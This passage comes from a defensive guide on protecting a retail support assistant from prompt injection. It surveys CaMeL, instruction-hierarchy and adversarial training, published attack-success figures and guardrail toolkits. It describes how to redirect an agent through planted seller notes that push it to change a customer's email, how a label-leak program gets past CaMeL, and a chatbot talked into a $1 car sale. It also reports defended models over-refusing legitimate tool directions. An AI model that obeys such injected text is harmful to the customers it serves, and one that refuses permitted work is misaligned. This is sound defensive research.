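The two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so CaMeL had little room to improve their results on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. Flash Lite's figure is probably low because the model is weak. It completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so it may also have been unable to carry out the attacker's.

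CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that one agent delegates to four others, it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers have to describe the exact format of every result, which is manageable with five tools.

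Policies can reduce task completion much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policies and with no attack, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each model. Each figure comes from only 48 runs and has a margin of error above 20 points, but the drop is large. The paper also cites a similar result on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

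*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks under a strict policy. That is hard to reconcile with the banking result, although AgentDojo also covers other kinds of task. Tallam and Miller cite an unrelated paper for the figure, so the rerun is better evidence.

The rerun also shows how much each part of CaMeL contributes. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file that the task itself does not require. A program written before the attack arrives normally won't contain it, so these attacks fail even without labels. In the other 47, the program already contains what the attacker needs, and the attacker only has to change the data. Without policies, 5 attacks succeeded in the 622 runs that finished, compared with none in 588 with policies.

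Two of the five successful attacks came from a task that should have been safe without policies. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that translated each instruction in the file into a tool call, which let the attacker choose the tools. The retailer should therefore refuse programs that let an outsider's text select a tool, even if a customer asks the assistant to "do whatever the seller's email says".

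CaMeL's extra model calls also make it slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence, more than any other defence tested. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails one after another could take over ten seconds, which is too slow for a live chat. They suggest reusing plans for common requests. A reused plan that a developer has reviewed is very similar to a flow, and the retailer could write most of its plans by hand because it has only five tools.

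### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a path to the program, but the text may still determine which existing path the program takes. For example, if a program issues a refund when the seller's email confirms a return and calls an employee otherwise, the seller controls that choice. The problem grows with the number of branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, whose planner must prepare for many possible situations. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, and 24 of them depended on a model's answer. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo had fewer than four branches.

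A more basic limit is that the data itself can be false. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that always tracks labels but lets the privileged model approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks without attacks. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

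Randori blocks this attack if its designers remove the option to approve untrusted data, but then it can't pay a genuine bill from a file either. According to Garby and colleagues, the same kind of payment was one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside their threat model. A label records that a number came from a file, but not whether the file is genuine. The retailer has the same problem if a seller falsely confirms a return. It can check the parcel's tracking record, which the seller does not control, or accept the loss up to the limits in `issue_refund`.

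Like Progent and ClawGuard, CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. An impostor's message goes straight to the privileged model, which may write the program the impostor wants. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's message for suspicious phrases, but an impostor can ask politely to change an email address, as the Instagram attackers did. `change_email` therefore still has to send its code to the old address.

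The reply to the customer is another gap. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final reply, so a summary of a document may repeat an instruction hidden in it. The summary may also pass on a lie, such as the seller's false recall notice. The retailer can leave the seller's note out of the reply. If the customer needs to see it, ordinary code can display it in a separate box that names the seller as its author.

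Finally, the label tracking can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues describe a program that gets a secret past CaMeL's labels. It starts with two variables, A and B, both true. It sets A to false if an account balance exceeds some amount, then sets B to false if A is still true, and sends an email if B is true. The email therefore reveals that the balance is high. But CaMeL updates a variable's label only on a branch that the program takes, and when the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed B. A legitimate request is unlikely to produce such a program, so the flaw matters most if an attacker can influence the plan. Randori's interpreter has computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak.

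Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that uses two models and labels, and refuses forbidden tool calls. An attacker who sees the arguments of a refused call can learn about the private data behind them, but learns nothing from the tool's name. Error messages in the retailer's chat window should therefore leave out the arguments.

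### Plans in a conversation

A support assistant can rarely plan a whole conversation in advance, because the customer may ask about a delivery, read the answer and then decide to cancel. The assistant can write a new program after each message, but this is harder than writing one for a single request. *LACUNA* (2026) used τ²-bench's simulated customer service to test a different system that works this way and keeps earlier results available as variables. The system rejected 22.4% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote for the retail tasks, compared with 8.6% on a single-turn research benchmark, and each rejection makes the customer wait for another attempt.

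Writing a new program each turn also creates a security problem, because the privileged model needs the context of the customer's latest message. If the software gives it the full transcript, it also reads any untrusted text shown in earlier replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness between cooperating agents. They asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data safely, but the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its privileged model added an email sending the applicants' data to an outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark crossed between agents in this way.

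The solution is to send instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but sees only the names of the data values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This reduced attack success to zero for all five models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 percentage points, in addition to the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

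The retailer could apply the same separation between turns. The privileged model would receive the customer's earlier messages in full, but a variable name would replace the seller's note in any reply that had displayed it. If the customer then wrote "do what he suggests", the privileged model would not have access to the seller's suggestion. It could have the quarantined model choose from a short list, such as a return or a replacement, and ask the customer to confirm the result. But if she copies the seller's words into the chat herself, the privileged model will treat them as her request.

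## Choosing a model that resists injected instructions

Even with isolation, a model has to read text that an outsider may have written. The quarantined model reads the seller's email, and the privileged model reads anything the customer pastes into the chat. Whether an injected instruction works then depends on the model. Developers train their models to resist these instructions, but some models resist them far better than others.

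### Ranking instructions by origin

In 2024 OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflict. OpenAI's newer training dataset, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), has four ranks, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI keeps the system rank mostly for its own instructions, so the retailer's system prompt normally has developer rank. The customer's messages have user rank, and the seller's note has tool rank because it arrives in a tool result.

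The model should start with the replies that the highest-ranking instructions permit, and each lower rank can then narrow that set. Suppose the retailer's system prompt forbids the assistant to promise discounts. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model should reply in Spanish without promising a discount. If she demands a discount, no permitted reply satisfies her, so the model should ignore the demand. The rule gives less protection against requests that no higher-ranking instruction forbids. For example, a seller's note that asks the assistant to praise his other goods may not conflict with anything in the system prompt.

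To train a model on such conflicts, developers need attacks that are hard to resist and a reliable way to grade the replies. Guo and colleagues found it difficult to generate both together, so they first write a task with a high-priority instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a Python program that checks the reply. The program must grade correctly whatever the lower-ranking messages contain. The model then receives adversarial messages designed to make it break the rule, and earns a reward when its reply passes the check. They use a program because an attack might manipulate a model acting as judge. But most returns policies are more complex than the rules a short program can check.

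*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained reasoning models to consider how the user's request relates to the system prompt before they answer.

Training a model on the instruction hierarchy does not guarantee much resistance. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model it released in 2025, on the hierarchy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked this model with a program that kept rewriting its injections, for up to 248 attempts per task, and hijacked 37 of 40 tasks.

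### Marking untrusted text

A company that cannot train its own model can at least mark untrusted text in the prompt. With spotlighting, the software puts delimiters around each tool result, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat everything between them as data. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result.

He and colleagues tried spotlighting and sandwiching on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo tasks each. The average attack success rate was 33.3% without a defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with sandwiching. Spotlighting helped most against crude attempts to override the user's request. It made almost no difference against an attack that imitates chat markers, which succeeded in 46.2% of tasks without spotlighting and 45.7% with it. Spotlighting also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed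 from 61.9% to 57.7%. Since adaptive attacks can beat it almost every time, the retailer can use it as an easy extra defence but shouldn't rely on it.

Reserved markers that outsiders cannot type are more secure than ordinary delimiters, but the model has to learn what they mean, which takes training.

### Training on simulated attacks

Meta-SecAlign, a defence from 2025, illustrates this training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes its method and improves on it. The training data starts with ordinary exercises, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. The software inserts an instruction from another exercise at the beginning or end of the text. It then pairs a good answer, which the undefended model gave without the injection, with a bad one that carries out the injected instruction. SecPO uses 19,157 such pairs.

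Meta-SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes good answers more likely relative to bad ones. The loss for each pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) and

m = β × [log(P(good | injected) / P(bad | injected)) − log(P₀(good | injected) / P₀(bad | injected))]

P is the model in training, P₀ is the undefended model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as m rises, so training rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the undefended model does.

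Chen and colleagues point out that the undefended model is a poor standard because it often obeys the injection. Suppose it is four times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one. A model that is equally likely to give either has already improved on that, so m is positive. SecPO replaces "injected" with "clean" in the second half of the formula, so the standard becomes the undefended model reading the same text without the injection. On that clean text, the undefended model might be 1,000 times as likely to give the good answer as the bad one. A model that is equally likely to give either now has a strongly negative m, so the loss pushes it much harder toward the good answer.

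SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each exercise, one model proposes injections and another scores how well they work, for a total of 240 attempts against the model in training. The most successful injection goes into the training data. Chen and colleagues ran this search while training Llama-3.1-8B and reused the injections for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
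|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed attack on 949 AgentDojo tasks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, up to 800 adaptive attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, 1,838 fixed attacks from the DTaP benchmark | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign looks excellent in the first row and almost useless in the second, so a buyer who saw only the 2.2% would have badly misjudged it. Both of SecPO's changes helped on a separate benchmark of simple instructions, where adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign in 93.7% of cases. Using stronger attacks in training alone reduced this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

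Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked against SecPO. The attackers often presented the action they wanted as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the attacker claimed in a project's instructions that its tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran extra, insecure code. Similarly, a seller could write that the shop must update the customer's email address before it can show a delivery date.

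Like CaMeL, SecPO assumes an honest user, so it does not train the model to doubt an impostor in the chat. It also depends on the software to mark untrusted text correctly.

### Resistance without refusing to work

Defensive training can also teach a model to ignore legitimate directions in tool results. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The undefended model finds the verification code through its tools and completes the change. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code. The paper attributes this to training that often penalizes the model for following directions in tool results but rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones. The retailer's assistant needs to follow some of these directions. For example, if `find_order` returns a message that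 the boots are in a second parcel with its own number, the assistant should look up that number.

RAISED therefore has the undefended model invent tasks that require such directions. The same model solves each task and separately writes injections for the tool results. RAISED then trains a second copy to match the word-by word probabilities that the first produces on the clean task, whether or not the second copy's input contains an injection. The legitimate directions appear in both the clean and injected versions, so the trained copy learns to ignore only what the attacker added.

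On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% and increased utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Ordinary task completion fell by one percentage point. SecAlign++, a close relative of Meta-SecAlign, was equally resistant but reduced ordinary task completion by seven points. The attacks were fixed, so these results don't show how well RAISED would resist an attacker who adapts.

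Whether researchers find a loss of usefulness depends on what they measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen et al. found no loss from Meta-SecAlign in tests of knowledge, mathematics and simple instructions. But when He et al. tested a Meta-SecAlign version of the same model on AgentDojo's tool tasks, completion fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. Commercial models can have this problem too. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, Chen et al. found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, in large part because of excessive refusals.

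### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often mention how many successful attacks they have trained against. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection gives a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 training tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on the collections in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to behave as it does when there is no attack. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

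They then tested each trained model on 40 other tasks with three attacks not used in its training, one fixed and two adaptive. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful attack. The last column is for their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
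| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith collected more injections than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on them produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. He et al. explain that an attack tool that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps reusing it in new words. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording or randomness in the text rather than technique. The trained model may then resist thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the rest. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique.

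The evidence for "three of four" is thin. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), and the results differ by only one or two tasks. On Qwen, where PISmith collected 7,132 injections and RL-Hammer 4,282, the larger collection did much worse with one kind of training and slightly better with the other. PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the best defence, so size itself does no harm. A lack of variety is a plausible explanation, but He and colleagues do not claim it is the only cause, and they have not compared their model's variety grades with human judgement.

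The full PIPETTE method also trains the model to check before each action whether a tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against both small models. Adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. Fixed attacks had already worked on these tasks against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so they were hard cases. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

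### What developers publish

A model's measured resistance to injected instructions depends heavily on the test. Against Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, the best adaptive attack succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the test by He and colleagues and 95.1% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Published figures for commercial models also vary with the test.

The newest comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company whose Frontier Hazard Tracker tests models from many developers. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.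 Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst at resisting injections.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes an earlier Gray Swan test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is for Anthropic's own software, and a retailer that builds on the model alone may not get the same safeguards.

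OpenAI uses a different measure. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI scored the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which is not directly comparable to Gemini's 2.3%. If OpenAI counts single attempts, and if attempts are independent, the failure rate within 15 attempts would be about 35%. The attacks and tasks also differ, so converting the figures to the same measure would still not show which model is safer.

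The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings, neither of which resembles a support chat with five tools. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A system that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to one the test missed. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack Claude Code's automatic approval mode in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

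Published figures are still good enough to rule models out when the gap is as large as 2.3% against 94.3% on the same test. A gap between 2.3% and 2.5% is too small to matter to the retailer. When a developer offers only a count of attacks, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how the model did against hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

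### Testing the candidates, including the cheap ones

To choose among the remaining models, the retailer has to run them on its own tasks, with its own system prompt and tools. It should run each task once without an attack and again with injections in places where outsiders can write, such as the seller's note. Some tests should put the attack in the customer's message, since much of the published research assumes an honest user. The team should count every harmful call that the model attempts, even if the tool refuses it, because the checks inside `change_email` will otherwise make a vulnerable model look as good as a resistant one.

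Suppose the first model attempts the attacker's call in 1 of 40 attacked tasks and completes 30 of the same 40 tasks when there is no attack. The second attempts the call in 4 and completes 38. If all four calls were to `change_email`, the second model is probably the better choice, because the tool requires a code sent to the customer's old address. If the second model instead told customers about a false recall or discount in those four tasks, the first may be the better choice despite its lower completion rate, because no tool check covers what the assistant says.

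The team also has to test every other model in the product. A company may pay for a strong model to talk to customers and use a cheaper one to summarise long conversations, sort messages or take over when the main model is unavailable. Chen and colleagues collected results from tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which attackers adapted their attacks to each model. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 14.3% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 83.3%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 97.6%, though its system prompt encouraged it to act independently.

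A less resistant summariser can undo the main model's resistance. If it reads the seller's note and writes "the customer wants her email address changed" into the conversation history, the main model has no sign that the request came from a seller. The retailer can use a more resistant model for the summaries or keep sellers' notes out of them. Price and size alone do not show how resistant a model is. In Chen and colleagues' own tests with up to 800 attempts per task, Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 90.0% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SecPO.

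## Adding rails and filters from security toolkits

A retailer that rents its model cannot retrain it when a new attack appears, but it can check the model's inputs and outputs. Several toolkits offer ready-made detectors and rails for this.

### How NeMo Guardrails handles a message

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is the toolkit closest to dialogue engineering. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe a runtime that works as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write its rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python. An illustrative script for the retailer's assistant could look like this:

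```
define user ask to cancel order
  "I'd like to cancel my order"
  "Please don't send the boots I bought on Monday"

define user ask for programming help
  "Can you fix my Python script?"
  "Write a function that sorts a list"

define bot explain scope
  "I can help with orders, deliveries and returns."

define flow cancel order
  user ask to cancel order
  $found = execute show_cancellable_orders
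  if $found
    bot ask customer to choose
  else
    bot say nothing can be cancelled

define flow refuse programming help
  user ask for programming help
  bot explain scope
```

Suppose a customer writes "Stop the boots, I found a cheaper pair". The runtime first prompts the model for the message's canonical form, a short standard paraphrase, which here should be `ask to cancel order`. According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the prompt contains general instructions, a sample conversation, the current conversation and the five example messages most similar to the new one. A canonical form is much like an intent in an older assistant, but the model generates it freely, so it can produce one that no developer has defined.

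The runtime then chooses the next step. If a flow matches the canonical form, ordinary code takes the step from the flow. Here the step is to run `show_cancellable_orders`, a Python function that the retailer has to write. The function could display the customer's own unshipped orders with a button beside each, so the model never has to supply an order number. If no flow matches, the model proposes the next step. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel assistant has a flow for bus tickets and should improvise a similar one when a customer wants a flight.

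Finally, the runtime produces the reply. It uses the developers' wording if there is any, as with `explain scope`, and otherwise prompts the model to write a message that fits the chosen step.

When a flow matches, it controls the conversation about as tightly as a flow in CALM. The model has more freedom in the improvised steps, and whether a flow matches can depend on how a message is worded. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* warns that the toolkit sometimes generalizes wrongly from the canonical forms, so rails miss some messages or trigger unexpectedly. For example, a customer might write that his order is stuck and that he needs a small script to release it. If the model labels this as a question about an order, the flow that refuses programming help never starts.

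### Where the rails run

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts rails by the stage at which they run. The table's last column gives a possible use at the retailer.

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model answers a message | Flag a message that looks like an attack or has nothing to do with shopping |
| Retrieval | Before a retrieved document enters the prompt | Cut readers' comments from a help-centre article |
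| Dialogue | When the runtime chooses the next step | Keep a cancellation to its fixed steps |
| Execution | Before and after a custom action | Check what goes into `show_cancellable_orders` and what comes out |
| Output | Before the customer sees the reply | Block links to other websites, or prices that differ from the database |

This arrangement can easily miss the seller's note, because the note reaches the model in a tool result, while the toolkit's own jailbreak and topic models check only the input, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. NVIDIA has also added rails for the traffic between the model and its tools, but these check form. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that a call must name a declared tool and have arguments in the declared format, and a result must belong to an earlier call. The rails block anything that fails these checks.

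The rail allows a `change_email` call with the seller's address because the call is well-formed. It also allows the note, because it does not check the content of tool results. A forged tool result can pass too if the attacker also forges the call it answers, since the rail only compares messages within one request. The retailer could write its own action to scan sellers' notes, but it gains more by keeping the notes away from the model that has the tools.

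NVIDIA does not claim that rails can replace the checks inside the tools. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* recommends leaving authentication and authorization to the application that owns the data. The company's security guidelines propose treating the model as a web browser that the user fully controls. A developer who would not expose `issue_refund` directly to the internet should not expose it to the model in the same form.

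### The 2023 tests and what has changed

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts. Half were requests for harmful content that had worked well against other models, and half were ordinary questions. The rails prompted a model with a yes-or-no question about each message and each reply.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked without rails | With input and output rails | Ordinary prompts blocked with both |
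|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 24% | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 93% | About 99% | 2% |

These figures are dated because both models are obsolete. The rails also added little to the model that already refused most harmful requests. The only attacks tested were requests for harmful content, so the test is weak evidence about injections such as the seller's note.

In another test, the models had to find the canonical form of 231 banking messages with 77 intents. text-davinci-003 got 77% exactly right and gpt-3.5-turbo only 38%, largely because gpt-3.5-turbo worded the forms differently. Accepting forms with a similar meaning raised the figures to 82% and 73%. With only one example message per intent in the database, text-davinci-003 got 50% exactly right. A developer who writes two examples for each flow, as in the script above, can therefore expect some missed messages, though current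 models probably need fewer examples.

The toolkit also had a fact-checking rail, which used a model to check whether the evidence it was given supported the reply, and was right 80% of the time. It would not protect the retailer from a false discount in a reader's comment, because the comment is part of the evidence and supports the reply.

Since then NVIDIA has added dedicated safety models and more than 30 built-in rails, many of which call other companies' services. The larger change is a second engine, IORails, which version 0.21.0 introduced to save time by running input and output rails in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. IORails does not run Colang's dialogue flows, retrieval rails or custom actions, so a company that wants those must use the older engine, LLMRails. The recommended set-up chooses IORails automatically if IORails supports the whole configuration. Many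 users can now do without Colang, the main idea of the 2023 paper, because input and output rails are the most common kinds. Colang 2.0, a redesign of the language, is still in beta, and version 1.0 remains the default, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*.

A retailer that already has flows in CALM or its own code can use the faster engine just for filtering. It should check the logs after setup, because a misspelled tool rail name makes the software switch to LLMRails and skip the IORails tool checks, with only a warning in the log. The `require_iorails` setting turns this switch into an error.

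### The other toolkits, and which still get updates

Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall has less to do with dialogue. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues present it in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) as a "final layer of defense" for agents, with three components. PromptGuard 2, a detector, scans both users' messages and untrusted data, according to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, so the retailer could use it on sellers' notes. Agent Alignment Checks scans the model's reasoning for signs that it has strayed from the user's task. CodeShield scans for insecure code, so it is useful for programming assistants but not for a shop assistant that writes no code.

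Agent Alignment Checks could detect an attack that PromptGuard misses. Suppose the seller politely claims in the note that the shop must update the customer's email address before it can show a delivery date. The note may look harmless on its own, but the model's plan to call `change_email` does not fit a question about order 48213. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the component prevents indirect injections better than earlier approaches, though they call it experimental. The component is less likely to help against a false discount, because telling a customer about an offer fits the assistant's job.

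Llama Guard, also from Meta, has a similar name but a different purpose. Willison (2023) described the first version as a model trained to spot toxic content in messages and replies, and said it did little about prompt injection. Meta (2025) presents Llama Guard 4 as an update that covers both text and images. A company that installs only Llama Guard has a content filter, which is not designed to catch the seller's request to change an email address because that request is not toxic.

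LLM Guard is a Python package of scanners, which DEV.co lists as covering toxicity, passwords and other secrets, computer code, prompt injection and factual consistency. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the competing vendor Grepture, that the package's repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. The package still installs and runs, but nobody can add fixes to that repository. Its owner, Protect AI, had by then become part of Palo Alto Networks, according to Protect AI's blog. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a fork whose maintainers promise security updates. The retailer would have to find out who they are before letting their code read its customers' messages.

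The large cloud providers sell filters as hosted services, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which VIPS lists in its teaching material as an alternative to NeMo Guardrails. The provider runs and updates the checks, so the retailer needs no hardware for them. But the provider also receives the text of shoppers' conversations, and the retailer has less control over when the detector changes.

| Toolkit | What it inspects | Where it runs | Maintenance |
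|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Messages, retrieved text, dialogue steps, tool calls, replies | Between the application and the model, on the company's servers | Active, with version 0.24.1 the newest release found |
| LlamaFirewall | Messages, untrusted data, the model's reasoning, generated code | Inside the company's own software | Probably active |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and images in messages and replies | As a separate model, on the company's servers or through Meta's API | Unclear |
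| LLM Guard | Messages and replies | Inside a Python application | Original archived in July 2026, with a fork by others |
| Hosted cloud filters | Whatever the company sends | On the provider's servers | The provider's responsibility |

The evidence of maintenance is stronger for NeMo Guardrails than for Meta's tools. NVIDIA publishes detailed notes for each release, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the toolkit as part of Red Hat's own platform, which gives a second company a reason to keep it working. sekaigate's *LLM*, a list of security projects, has the date 31 March 2026 beside PurpleLlama, the collection that includes Meta's tools, but doesn't explain what the date means. However, Chennabasappa and colleagues say that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

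### Free programming help from a burger chain

People often try to use a shop's assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot. Fast Company describes a wave of posts in 2026 claiming that the McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code, including one that advised readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. Many of the posts used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent. A nearly identical story about Chipotle's assistant, Pepper, had spread in March. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, said that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code.

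Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's because it came from a named employee rather than an anonymous source and includes a technical claim that can be checked. Still, a viral screenshot is poor evidence because anyone can quickly edit one.

The reports about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, are better supported. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users repeatedly got Rufus to answer questions unrelated to shopping. In one case, it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. In another, it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Reddit users claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter and that they could argue the assistant out of its role. Lasso, a security company, reported that Rufus would answer almost any question, at Amazon's expense. Most of this comes from outsiders,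 and it is unclear how often the methods worked.

Topical rails are meant to prevent this. The Colang script above has one for programming, but no list of forbidden subjects can cover everything users might ask about, such as tax returns. It is better to list what the assistant should discuss and give the `explain scope` reply to everything else. Even then, it is difficult to decide what counts as in scope. A customer may ask which tent suits the Alps, then how to avoid altitude sickness, then how the lungs work because her son has homework on it. A strict rail annoys her by blocking the second question, while a lenient one lets the assistant help with the homework.

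The retailer can cap the length of replies and the number of messages per account, which limits the cost without judging the subject of each message. The caps make the assistant tedious to use for programming, but customers asking about parcels will rarely notice them.

Topical rails do little against the worst attacks in the retailer's table, because those attacks are on topic. The Instagram attackers made support requests, and a support assistant has to discuss refund claims, including false ones. In 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, and got it to offer a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. A topical rail would have allowed that conversation because it was about buying a car, but an output rail that compares prices with the database would have caught the offer.

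### Nine attacks and a thousand false alarms

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose customers send the retailer's assistant 100,000 messages a day and 10 of them are attacks. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will catch 9 attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

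In general, if a is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

The table applies this to four detectors, with the same 10 attacks in 100,000 messages.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
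| 99% | 1% | About 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

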